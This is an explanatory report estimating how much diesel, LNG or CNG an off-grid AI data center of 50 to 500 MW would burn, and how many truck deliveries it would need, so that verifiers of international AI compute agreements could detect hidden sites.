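# Fuel deliveries by truck and rail for AI data centers that generate their own power without a gas pipeline

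## Why would fuel deliveries matter to finding hidden AI compute?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialised chips for training and running AI models. The chips draw electricity day and night. Most operators get it from the public grid, and a growing number generate some or all of it on site, usually by burning natural gas delivered by pipeline. A site with neither a grid connection nor a pipeline could still burn fuel for power, but trucks or trains would have to deliver that fuel for as long as the chips ran.

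An operator might accept the trouble of bringing in fuel by truck or rail in order to start sooner or to avoid detection. The second possibility concerns people who work on verification, the methods by which governments could check that states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI. Several groups have drafted international agreements that restrict how much computation ("compute") a developer may use. Such a limit fails if someone can assemble a large stock of chips that no inspector knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the absence of hidden data centers as something to verify, in addition to checking the sites that states have declared.

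### Why verifiers look for large electricity loads

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so the energy a site takes in limits how much computing it can do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) applies this principle to data centers where inspectors can install sensors. The principle can also guide a search for undeclared sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed that analysts obtain grid data through espionage, or measure grid activity with their own devices, and use it to roughly estimate the number of operations. They considered the method coarse and possibly useful only for detecting large violations.

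*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals, five of which include some form of power monitoring. The analyst looks in the utility's records for a high load that barely changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings do not have such a load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts (MW). A utility can therefore see a steady 10 MW load but cannot tell from the load alone that it comes from AI.

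When a data center generates its own power on site, the utility has no record of its electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of concealment relatively straightforward at any scale, and they add that policies asking data centers to bring their own generation may make it look normal. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, counted 46 US data centers, with a combined capacity of 56,000 MW, whose developers plan their own power supply; 90 percent of them were announced in 2025. Some of these sites will join the grid later, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports of Stargate Abilene in Texas. Some plans may also never be built, and Cleanview's updated count, *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, found no easy answer to how many of the projects are going ahead. Even so, the lack of a large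 utility account is becoming weak evidence either that a site has no large data center or that someone is hiding one.

An operator can run a data center without a utility meter, but the energy still has to reach the site. If it arrives as fuel, it has weight and volume, and at a typical generator efficiency a 50 MW load burns roughly 80,000 gallons of diesel a day.

Some operators could keep fuel deliveries from giving them away. A nuclear reactor, for example, runs for years between refuellings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They judge that a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts with some effort. Wasil and colleagues list another evasion, putting the data center inside a power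 plant. The plant's ordinary operation would then seem to explain the fuel deliveries.

The verification literature mostly treats off-grid power as a way to escape grid monitoring, and none of the papers discussed here estimates how much fuel deliveries would expose a site. Scher and Thiergart recommend surveillance of off-grid generation as well as of grids, but their entry on the subject moves on to reactors without estimating fuel use. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that underground sites with off-grid power would be an easier route to evasion than pods on the seabed, largely because technicians can reach the hardware, but they do not consider what the generators would burn. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten work out a fuel supply.

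### From the refinery or loading hub to the chips

Three fuels are realistic candidates for delivery by road or rail.

Refineries send diesel by pipeline, barge or train to storage terminals. Tank trucks or rail tank cars can carry it from there to the data center, where it keeps for months in steel tanks at ordinary temperature and pressure. Pumps feed it to diesel engines, or to turbines that can burn liquid fuel. Data center staff know diesel well because it is the usual fuel for backup generators, which a conventional site runs during tests and power cuts. An off-grid site would burn diesel all the time.

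Natural gas is mostly methane, and at ordinary pressure it takes up far too much room to carry by truck. To make liquefied natural gas (LNG), a plant chills the methane to about minus 162 degrees Celsius, which turns it into a liquid with roughly one six-hundredth of the volume. Insulated trailers carry the LNG, and insulated tanks store it on site. Some heat always leaks in and boils off part of the liquid, so LNG does not keep as well as diesel. A vaporiser warms it back into gas before use.

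To make compressed natural gas (CNG), a compressor forces the gas into strong cylinders mounted on a trailer. This needs no refrigeration, but the trailer carries much less energy than an LNG tanker of similar size. The driver commonly leaves the full trailer at the site to serve as the storage tank and takes an empty one back.

The industry calls regular deliveries of LNG or CNG a "virtual pipeline". Both fuels normally come from a loading hub on a physical pipeline, where the operator liquefies or compresses the gas, so a site without its own pipeline still depends on one within trucking or rail distance.

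From there, the process is the same for all three fuels. An engine or turbine turns a generator, transformers adjust the voltage, and the electricity runs the chips and their cooling equipment. More than half of the fuel's energy is typically lost as heat during generation, and nearly all the rest becomes heat in the data hall. An off-grid site therefore gives off much more heat than a grid-connected site with the same chips, because the heat from generating the grid-connected site's electricity is released at a power station elsewhere.

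### How many chips 50 to 500 megawatts would run

Researchers usually count AI chips in units of the H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, excluding the cooling of the building. The figure follows from Nvidia's specification of 10.2 kilowatts of power capacity for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. *Compute at Scale* (2023), an industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, cites the same specification. Teague and colleagues start from 70 MW for the chips alone and reach about 150 MW after adding the rest of the servers and the network switches.

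Newer chips do more work per watt. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its public catalogue, the AI hardware research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, now holds computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling). It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, which would reduce the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44.

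| Load | H100s at 1.3 kW each (Scher and Thiergart) | H100s at 1.5 kW each (Teague and colleagues) | H100-equivalents at 0.44 kW each (Epoch AI's 2028 projection for Omaha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 38,000 | 33,000 | 114,000 |
| 100 MW | 77,000 | 67,000 | 229,000 |
| 500 MW | 385,000 | 333,000 | 1,140,000 |

The counts come from simple division, and they are somewhat too high where the source leaves out cooling. They still show that a power figure soon goes out of date. A hidden cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s needs 130 to 150 MW if it uses H100s, but perhaps 50 MW if it uses the mix of chips that Epoch AI expects in Omaha. Its fuel needs fall by about the same factor.

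This power range is large by industry standards but no longer exceptional. Omaha is near the middle of it today. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 110 to 225 data centers above 100 MW. If developers build them as planned, the self-powered projects in Cleanview's first count will average about 1,200 MW each, more than twice the upper end of the power range.

There may be enough untraced chips to fill such a site in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's ownership data, note that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect many of the others to be traceable too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Large numbers of chips can also move outside official channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025,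 with a median of 660,000. The total would be enough for a 500 MW site of H100s, though the chips did not necessarily go to one place, or to a hidden one.

### What size of site verifiers think they can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if its operator makes no effort to hide it. They base this limit on cooling equipment. Above 5 to 10 MW, operators tend to install cooling towers or big water-cooled chiller plants, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or a supermarket.

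The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from a single image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this doesn't establish the smallest data center that a determined search could find. The classifier's success on the larger data centers also doesn't show how many ordinary factories it would wrongly flag if someone ran it over a whole country.

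Satellites should find a site of 50 MW or more that looks like a data center, whatever supplies its power. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less confident about finding deliberately disguised sites. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. By their rule of thumb of one kilowatt per chip, that is 10 to 100 MW, which overlaps with the lower part of the range considered here. They also say that active concealment has not been studied enough, so the upper figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

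Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about searching for buildings, because training no longer has to happen in one place. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could be split across 20 sites of 5,000 each, with each site drawing about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. Splitting the cluster would not reduce the total fuel the operator must buy, but it would cut deliveries to each site to a twentieth. Deliveries would be most conspicuous at a single site drawing 50 to 500 MW.

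### What it means to notice a site

"Noticed" can refer to findings that are far apart.

People need no expertise to notice fuel deliveries. A neighbour, driver or highway officer may mention that tankers keep turning in at the same gate, even if they don't know what the fuel is for.

Anyone who can estimate the number and size of fuel deliveries to a site can work out roughly how much electricity it could make, and from that infer that it has a large power plant. Satellite images of generators or tanks might support that conclusion.

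Fuel deliveries help little with the harder task of identifying AI compute, because mines, smelters and cryptocurrency operations also burn fuel for steady power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, or even reliably tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish data centers in images, but an off-grid site might lack the usual grid substation, and its generators might look like those of any remote plant. Even at Omaha, which is not hidden, Epoch AI calls its identification of Google DeepMind as the chips' user speculative.

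Still, an investigator can start asking questions without proof of AI compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would allow challenge inspections of suspected sites based on "credible information". A 100 MW power plant with no known customer might be part of that information, although the treaty's executive council would have to agree to the inspection by consensus.

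### Who is hiding, and from whom

A company is poorly placed to hide a site from its own government, which controls the airspace, can demand records from utilities and fuel suppliers, and can send someone to the site. Suppliers and drivers have no particular reason to lie for the company. Scher and Thiergart accept that looking for data centers may be enough in this less adversarial setting.

A state that hides a site from other states holds most of those powers itself. It can keep fuel records secret, close the roads around a military base and draw on the armed forces' own fuel supply. It may also have reactors. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the cooperation of utilities and that aerial surveillance needs access to airspace, both of which a hostile state can refuse. Other governments can still use satellites, which need no permission, as well as spies and whistleblowers.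 Fuel deliveries make the site harder to hide from spies and whistleblowers because they bring drivers, dispatchers and depot staff into contact with it. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

Under the draft treaty, a state would also promise not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct other parties' satellites and similar means of observation. Once the council called an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another party could watch the site and search any vehicle that left.

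## How much fuel does a 50 to 500 megawatt load burn in a day?

To calculate how much fuel a power plant burns in a day, you need the load, the efficiency of the generators, and the energy in a gallon or cubic foot of fuel. Operators need this calculation to plan fuel deliveries, and observers need it to infer a power plant from its deliveries.

American engineers state a generator's efficiency as its heat rate, the number of British thermal units (Btu) of fuel energy it burns to make one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. A load of 1 MW uses 1,000 kWh every hour, so a day's fuel follows from one multiplication:

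Fuel energy per day (Btu) = load (MW) × 24 × 1,000 × heat rate (Btu per kWh)

Dividing the Btu required by the fuel's energy content per gallon or cubic foot gives the volume burned. One kWh of electricity equals 3,412 Btu, so a generator with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh turns 38 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity. A less efficient generator has a higher heat rate and burns proportionally more fuel for the same output.

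### Two heating values for the same fuel

Burning diesel or natural gas produces water vapour, which carries off part of the energy. A fuel's higher heating value includes that energy, while its lower heating value excludes it. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) uses higher heating values in its statistics, as is common in the United States, but European calculations typically use lower heating values.

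The gap between a fuel's higher and lower heating values is large enough to throw off an estimate of daily fuel use. *Fuel Properties Comparison*, a US Department of Energy table from the Alternative Fuels Data Center, lists diesel at 138,490 Btu per gallon on the higher value and 128,488 on the lower, a difference of 7 percent. It lists LNG at 23,726 and 21,240 Btu per pound, a difference of 10 percent.

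A Bloom Energy data sheet (2026) uses both the lower and higher heating values of natural gas. The company makes fuel cells, which convert gas to electricity without burning it. It advertises an efficiency of up to 65 percent on the lower heating value, or 5,249 Btu per kWh. The best heat rate on the same sheet is 5,811 Btu per kWh because Bloom Energy calculates it on the higher heating value. Dividing 5,249 by the higher heating value of gas would underestimate the site's gas use by about 10 percent. The base case uses the higher heating value for both the heat rate and the energy content of the gas.

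### The base case

EIA's *Energy conversion calculators* list diesel at 137,381 Btu per gallon and natural gas at 1,036 Btu per cubic foot, both estimates for 2026. The energy content of gas varies a little with its composition. The federal greenhouse gas reporting rule, as reproduced by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, uses 1,026 Btu per cubic foot, but the 1 percent difference is too small to matter here.

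The calculators have no entry for LNG, so its energy per gallon has to be calculated from other figures. *Alternative Fuels*, a table of fuel properties, lists LNG's density as 3.5 pounds per gallon. Multiplying that by the Department of Energy's figure of 23,726 Btu per pound gives an estimate of about 83,000 Btu per gallon. As a check, Climatiq's *Liquefied natural gas LNG* (2025) reproduces a US Environmental Protection Agency factor of 4.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gallon. Dividing that by the reporting rule's figure of 53.06 kilograms per million Btu (MMBtu) of natural gas gives an estimate of about 84,800 Btu per gallon. The base case uses 84,000, which lies between the two estimates.

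| Step | 50 MW | 100 MW | 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day (MW × 24 × 1,000) | 1.2 million kWh | 2.4 million kWh | 12 million kWh |
| Fuel energy (× 9,000 Btu per kWh) | 10,800 MMBtu | 21,600 MMBtu | 108,000 MMBtu |
| As diesel (÷ 137,381 Btu per gallon) | 78,600 gallons | 157,000 gallons | 786,000 gallons |
| The same diesel in barrels (÷ 42) | 1,870 | 3,740 | 18,700 |
| Weight of the diesel | 250 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |
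| As LNG (÷ 84,000 Btu per gallon) | 129,000 gallons | 257,000 gallons | 1.29 million gallons |
| Weight of the LNG | 200 tonnes | 410 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |
| As natural gas (÷ 1,036 Btu per cubic foot) | 10.4 million cubic feet | 20.8 million cubic feet | 104 million cubic feet |

The last row also applies to CNG, since compression shrinks the gas without changing its energy content. LNG takes up about 64 percent more room than the diesel it would replace but weighs roughly a fifth less.

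At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kilowatts per H100, a data center in the base case burns about two gallons of diesel per chip per day. The more efficient mix of chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha would need about 0.7 gallons per H100-equivalent per day.

A commercial gas contract provides an independent check on the gas figure. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a supply of 150 million cubic feet a day to a planned campus called Nexus Hubbard and estimates that this is enough for about 750 MW of the engines ordered for the site. This implies a heat rate of about 8,600 Btu per kWh, 4 percent below the base case.

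### How the choice of generator changes the result

A heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh is typical of a gas engine. EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* averages full-load tests of generators run by American utilities and independent power producers. In 2024 gas engines averaged 8,924 Btu per kWh, down from 9,375 in 2014. Simple-cycle gas turbines, which discard their hot exhaust, averaged 10,999. Combined-cycle plants, which use that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, averaged 7,548.

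New equipment burns less fuel per kilowatt-hour. EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) lists the plants the agency expects developers to build. Among them, a new aeroderivative turbine (a jet engine adapted for power generation) has a heat rate of 9,447 Btu per kilowatt-hour, and a new combined-cycle plant has a heat rate of 6,226. For gas engines, the trade magazine POWER published a 2020 EIA figure of 8,295 for a plant with four 5.6 MW units.

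For diesel, the engine maker's data are more useful than a fleet average that includes old machines. Caterpillar's *Cat C175-16 Diesel Generator Sets* lists a large model of the kind that data centers buy for backup. At its continuous rating of 2,500 kilowatts, the engine burns 174 gallons an hour, or 69.6 gallons per megawatt-hour. Caterpillar bases its fuel figures on the lower heating value, which would make the heat rate about 8,960 Btu per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the base case. On the higher heating value, it is about 9,560.

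The following table applies these heat rates to a constant load of 100 MW.

| Generator and fuel | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Fuel per day at 100 MW | Change from base case | Source of heat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells, gas | 5,811 to 7,127 | 13.5 to 16.5 million cubic feet | −35% to −21% | Bloom Energy |
| New combined cycle, gas | 6,226 | 14.4 million cubic feet | −31% | EIA |
| Existing combined cycle, gas | 7,548 | 17.5 million cubic feet | −16% | EIA |
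| Existing engines, gas | 8,924 | 20.7 million cubic feet | −1% | EIA |
| New aeroderivative turbine, gas | 9,447 | 21.9 million cubic feet | +5% | EIA |
| Existing simple-cycle turbines, gas | 10,999 | 25.5 million cubic feet | +22% | EIA |
| C175-16 engine, diesel | 9,560 | 167,000 gallons | +6% | Caterpillar |
| Existing engines, oil | 10,512 | 184,000 gallons | +17% | EIA |
| Existing simple-cycle turbines, oil | 13,083 | 229,000 gallons | +45% | EIA |

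The base case is therefore about right for LNG or CNG in engines and somewhat low for diesel. At 500 MW, the Caterpillar engine would burn 835,000 gallons a day instead of 786,000. *Refueling Diesel*, by Jim Kelly of Enchanted Rock, which sells gas generators, uses 73 gallons per megawatt-hour and reaches 873,600 gallons a day for a 500 MW data center. Kelly has a commercial reason to make diesel look impractical, but his consumption figure lies between Caterpillar's and the EIA fleet average.

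The most efficient options all use gas. Bloom Energy's fuel cells cannot run on diesel. The smaller of the two standard combined-cycle plants in EIA's assumptions produces 627 MW, more than any load considered here. Smaller combined-cycle plants exist, but a 50 or 100 MW site is more likely to use engines, simple-cycle turbines or fuel cells. Fuel cells that use 7,000 Btu per kWh, near the upper end of Bloom Energy's range, would cut a 50 MW site's fuel use from 10,800 to 8,400 MMBtu a day. Simple-cycle turbines that use 11,000 Btu per kWh would raise it to 13,200 MMBtu a day.

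Builders of AI data centers do not necessarily choose the most efficient generator. Holbrook and colleagues argue that computing now earns so much that accepting 30 percent lower efficiency for an earlier start is an easy decision. Lower efficiency raises the fuel bill at any site, and a site that depends on trucks also has to arrange more deliveries.

A site that receives 21,600 MMBtu of natural gas a day could be generating 100 MW with engines, 82 MW with typical simple-cycle turbines, or 155 MW with Bloom Energy's fuel cells at their highest efficiency. An observer who identified the type of generator would narrow the range considerably.

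Diesel engines with modern exhaust controls also need diesel exhaust fluid, a urea solution that helps remove nitrogen oxides. The Caterpillar model uses 13.4 gallons of it an hour at its continuous rating. A 500 MW site with 200 of these engines would use about 64,000 gallons a day, equal to nearly 8 percent of its diesel volume.

### Why spare generators add little fuel

An off-grid site needs more generators than its load requires, because engines break down and need servicing. Holbrook and colleagues assume that an engine runs 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. At that rate, a 50 MW site that needs 20 Caterpillar engines running must own at least 22, and a cautious operator would buy more.

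If the spare engines stay off until another engine fails, the site burns about 83,500 gallons a day regardless of how many spares there are. The operator may prefer to keep some spares running so that the remaining engines can pick up the load at once when one stops. Each engine then runs below full output, where it is less efficient. Caterpillar lists fuel use of 141.4 gallons an hour at 75 percent of the continuous rating and 108.3 at 50 percent, which is 8 percent and 24 percent more per megawatt-hour than at full output.

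Sharing the 50 MW among 25 engines would raise consumption by roughly 6 percent. Doubling the number of engines to 40, each at half load, would raise it by about a quarter, to 104,000 gallons a day.

Counting generators can give a misleading estimate of a site's fuel use. According to Holbrook and colleagues, OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 4.25 MW engines to power 1,400 MW of computing equipment. At the base-case heat rate, all the engines running at full output would burn at least 440 million cubic feet of gas a day. Powering the computing equipment alone would take about 290 million. Actual use should fall between the two, depending on the cooling load and how heavily the chips are used.

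The same caution applies to ordinary backup generators. The energy news outlet Latitude Media reports that an Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, or about 230 MW. Caterpillar describes typical standby use as 200 hours a year at an average of 70 percent of the rating. A backup fleet used this way would generate as much electricity in a year as an off-grid site of the same capacity would in six days. Latitude Media also reports that data centers have been using their backup generators more often, so actual use may exceed Caterpillar's typical figure, but it would have to increase many times over to resemble an off-grid supply.

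### Cooling and training loads that swing

Load here means all the power the site draws, so the base case already includes cooling and electrical losses. Someone who starts from the power of the computing equipment has to add them. If these came to 20 percent of the computing power, 100 MW of servers would make a 120 MW load and burn 189,000 gallons of diesel a day in the base case instead of 157,000. Hot weather would raise the figure further because cooling would use more power.

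Training an AI model also makes the load unsteady. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, then wait while they exchange results. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load at Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which threatened to wear out the turbine shafts. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries.

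These fluctuations make the generators harder to run but hardly affect the daily fuel total, which depends on average power. EIA assumes that batteries lose 15 percent of the energy that passes through them. At a 100 MW site whose load spends half its time at 90 MW and half at 110 MW, the batteries would absorb 10 MW half the time, or 5 MW on average. They would lose about 0.75 MW of that, adding less than 1 percent to the fuel burned.

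The fuel penalty can be larger with turbines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the low-emission burners in modern gas turbines meet emission limits only above roughly half of rated output, or about 35 percent with an upgrade. The operator has to size and schedule the turbines to stay above that level when the load dips, which may mean running them at inefficient settings.

Longer lulls do save fuel, but fuel use falls by a smaller percentage than the load. When a fault stops a training run, for example, the chips may draw much less power for minutes or hours. If the load on the Caterpillar engines fell by a quarter and all of them kept running, fuel use would fall by only 19 percent. Shutting some engines down would make up most of the difference. The base case assumes constant full load, so it overstates the fuel needs of a site whose chips are often idle.

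### A 90-day training run

A large training run that draws 100 MW for 90 days, for example, would use 216,000 megawatt-hours of electricity and 1.94 million MMBtu of fuel. That is 14.2 million gallons of diesel in the base case (15 million at Caterpillar's rate), 23 million gallons of LNG, or 1.9 billion cubic feet of gas. The diesel would weigh about 45,000 tonnes. If the site used H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, the run would burn about 180 gallons of diesel per chip. Spreading the run over 180 days on half the chips would halve the daily deliveries but leave the total about the same.

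### Compared with national use and a truck stop

These quantities are small relative to U.S. consumption. EIA's energy conversion examples list annual U.S. consumption of 7.40 billion barrels of petroleum and 32.51 trillion cubic feet of natural gas. A 500 MW site running on diesel for a year would use 6.8 million barrels, or about 0.09 percent of U.S. petroleum consumption. On natural gas, it would use 38 billion cubic feet, or 0.12 percent of U.S. gas consumption. The diesel for the 90-day run at 100 MW equals about 24 minutes of national petroleum consumption.

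The site's share of the diesel market would be larger, because petroleum also includes gasoline, jet fuel and other products. If diesel and heating oil together make up about a fifth of petroleum use, a 500 MW site would take about half a percent of their supply. That would be hard to detect in national statistics, because ordinary changes in weather or freight traffic could easily hide it.

A truck stop would have to fill about 520 trucks a day, assuming 150 gallons each, to sell as much diesel as a 50 MW site burns. With ten diesel lanes open around the clock, each lane would serve one truck every 27 minutes, which a large stop could plausibly manage. To match a 500 MW site, it would have to fill 5,200 trucks a day, leaving less than three minutes for each one to pull in, fill up and drive away.

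## How many trucks or rail cars would deliver it?

In the base case, a 500 MW site burns 786,000 gallons of diesel a day. One tank truck carries 8,000 gallons, according to Kelly, so the site would need about 98 tankers a day, or one every 15 minutes. It would need about 130 trailers a day with LNG, or 240 with CNG. A 50 MW site would need about 10 tankers, 13 LNG trailers or 24 CNG trailers a day.

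Whether an operator could sustain these deliveries depends on how far the trucks travel and how long they take to load and unload, because these determine how many trucks, drivers and unloading bays the site needs. Trains bring far more fuel per arrival, but because of US rules on LNG in rail tank cars, diesel is the only one of the three fuels that could easily come by rail.

### What one truck can carry

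Most US states limit the combined weight of a truck and its cargo to 80,000 pounds, according to NGVAmerica's *Hexagon to Unveil New TITAN®53 with World’s Largest Composite Cylinder Tanks* (2018). That limit affects the three fuels differently.

Diesel weighs about 7 pounds a gallon, so 8,000 gallons weigh 56,000 pounds and leave 24,000 for the tractor and the tank trailer. With a larger tank, a full truck would exceed the legal weight limit, though an operator with unusually light equipment might carry 8,500 gallons, which would reduce the 98 daily loads to 92. At 8,000 gallons, each truck delivers about 1,100 MMBtu.

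LNG is half as dense as diesel, so the size of the tank limits a load more than the weight of the fuel does. The trailer is a tank within a tank, with insulation and a vacuum between the two walls, and it has to fit within the legal length, width and height. A load of 10,000 gallons, a reasonable figure for a full-size trailer, weighs about 35,000 pounds and contains 840 MMBtu. The driver cannot fill the tank completely, because the liquid expands as it warms, and may leave a little in it after delivery to keep it cold for the next load.

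One supplier claims much less per trailer. *How Trailer-Mounted Power Generation Could Help the Data Center Energy Problem* (Robb, 2024) reports that a Sapphire Gas Solutions trailer can deliver up to 500 MMBtu of LNG, or about 6,000 gallons. The article does not explain the low figure, which may be a cautious round number or may reflect smaller trailers. If 500 MMBtu is typical, a 500 MW site would need 216 LNG deliveries a day instead of 129, which would remove most of LNG's advantage over CNG.

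Most of the weight of a CNG load is the container, because the gas travels at about 250 times atmospheric pressure and needs heavy cylinders to hold it. Hexagon Agility's *Mobile Pipeline TITAN* (2026) lists four modules with carbon-fibre cylinders that each ride on a truck chassis. The largest holds 507,500 cubic feet of gas weighing 23,100 pounds, and the empty module weighs 35,100 pounds. Under an 80,000-pound limit, that leaves 21,800 pounds for the tractor and chassis, which is tight. The second largest holds 448,200 cubic feet and weighs 50,000 pounds full, so an ordinary tractor could pull it comfortably.

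A CNG trailer also never delivers all the gas it holds, because the flow stops when the pressure in the cylinders falls to that of the site's fuel line. Hexagon Agility's *Mobile Pipeline X-STORE* (2025) gives a minimum residual pressure of 10 bar for a similar range of 250-bar modules. The 45-foot version has an internal volume of about 45 cubic metres and holds 13,540 cubic metres of gas when full. At 10 bar it still holds roughly 450 cubic metres, or a little over 3 percent of the full load.

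More gas stays in the trailer if the generators need fuel at high pressure. Some gas turbines need several tens of bar, and a trailer that stops flowing at 40 bar goes back with about 14 percent of its gas unless the site has a compressor to draw out more. Fast filling also heats the gas, so a trailer that reaches full pressure while hot holds less than its nominal load. Hexagon Agility warns customers that the volumes they receive will vary.

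A reasonable estimate for one CNG delivery is 450 MMBtu. Hexagon Agility's second-largest TITAN module delivers that much when emptied to 10 bar, and the largest does when emptied to about 40 bar.

A trailer with steel cylinders would carry much less gas. Hexagon Agility claims that its composite cylinders weigh 75 percent less than steel ones. If cylinders make up two-thirds of the largest module's empty weight, a steel version with the same full weight would hold about 200,000 cubic feet and deliver around 200 MMBtu. This estimate is rough because it relies on a manufacturer's claim about a competing product and a guess about the frame's weight. Steel trailers are still common, and a site that used them would need more than twice as many deliveries.

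### Loads, headway and movements

The number of loads per day is the base case's daily fuel divided by each of these payloads. The headway, or average time between arrivals, is 24 hours divided by that number. Each truckload means two trips through the gate, one in and one out.

| Delivery vehicle | Payload | Loads a day at 50 MW | Loads a day at 100 MW | Loads a day at 500 MW | Headway at 500 MW | Movements a day at 500 MW |
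|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel tank truck | 8,000 gallons (1,100 MMBtu) | 10 | 20 | 98 | 15 minutes | 196 |
| LNG trailer, full size | 10,000 gallons (840 MMBtu) | 13 | 26 | 129 | 11 minutes | 258 |
| LNG trailer, Robb's figure | 500 MMBtu | 22 | 43 | 216 | 7 minutes | 432 |
| CNG trailer, composite | 450 MMBtu | 24 | 48 | 240 | 6 minutes | 480 |
| CNG trailer, steel (estimate) | 200 MMBtu | 54 | 108 | 540 | 3 minutes | 1,080 |

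At 50 MW, the time between deliveries is ten times as long. A diesel tanker would arrive about every two and a half hours, or a composite CNG trailer about every hour.

Generators with a higher heat rate need more deliveries. Bloom Energy's fuel cells, at their most efficient, would reduce the 240 CNG loads to about 155, while typical simple-cycle turbines would raise them to about 290. The Caterpillar diesel engine would need 104 tankers instead of 98. Delivering the 64,000 gallons of diesel exhaust fluid needed each day, at about 9 pounds a gallon, would take about ten more tankers.

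In Robb's article, Sapphire's chief executive, Sam Thigpen, said the company could supply off-grid customers with 5 to 100 MW of continuous power. At Robb's figure of 500 MMBtu a trailer, 100 MW would take 43 deliveries a day. Thigpen also said Sapphire had delivered 3 billion cubic feet of gas by truck around North America. A 500 MW site would burn that much in 29 days.

### Trucks, drivers and bays for a 500 MW diesel site

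Suppose 98 tankers a day supply a 500 MW site from a fuel terminal 90 miles away. If they average 45 miles an hour, the drive takes two hours each way. Assume that loading takes an hour and that the stop at the site, including the gate check and paperwork, takes another hour.

The number of trucks on site at any moment follows from a simple rule:

Vehicles on site = arrivals per hour × dwell time in hours

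At 98 arrivals a day, or 4.1 an hour, about four tankers are on site on average if each stays for one hour. If each spends 45 minutes of that hour at an unloading bay, about three bays are in use on average.

Three bays would not be enough, because trucks do not arrive at even intervals. The standard queueing formula for random arrivals and varying unloading times gives an average wait of about 26 minutes with four bays and under two minutes with six. The operator would probably build six or seven, so that one could close for repairs. Each bay needs a pump, a hose connection and a paved area that can contain a spill. Fuel depots run bays like these every day, and none of the work is technically difficult.

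A similar calculation gives the number of trucks:

Fleet = loads per day × round-trip time in days

Each round trip takes six hours, so delivering 98 loads a day requires 25 trucks running around the clock. A driver can make two trips in a 12-hour shift, so the site needs 49 shifts a day, or 69 drivers if each works five shifts a week. Allowing for trucks under repair and drivers on leave would add perhaps a tenth to each number.

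The number of trucks needed depends heavily on distance. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour rest. At 45 miles an hour, a driver cannot make a round trip in one shift if the terminal is more than about 250 miles away.

| Distance to the terminal | Round trip | Trucks | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 4 hours | 17 | 46 |
| 90 miles | 6 hours | 25 | 69 |
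| 180 miles | 10 hours | 41 | 138 |
| 270 miles, with a rest on the way | 24 hours | 98 | 172 |

The table assumes that drivers on the longest route make four trips a week. The operator could shorten that round trip by having a fresh driver take over the truck, which would require fewer trucks but about the same amount of driving. At every distance, 98 tankers arrive at the site each day.

Kelly argues that refuelling a 500 MW site by truck is close to impossible. In his example, a conventional data center's backup generators have burned 48 hours' worth of diesel, and the site needs 219 tanker loads at short notice, probably during the same emergency that cut the power. Haulers do not keep 200 spare trucks and drivers on standby.

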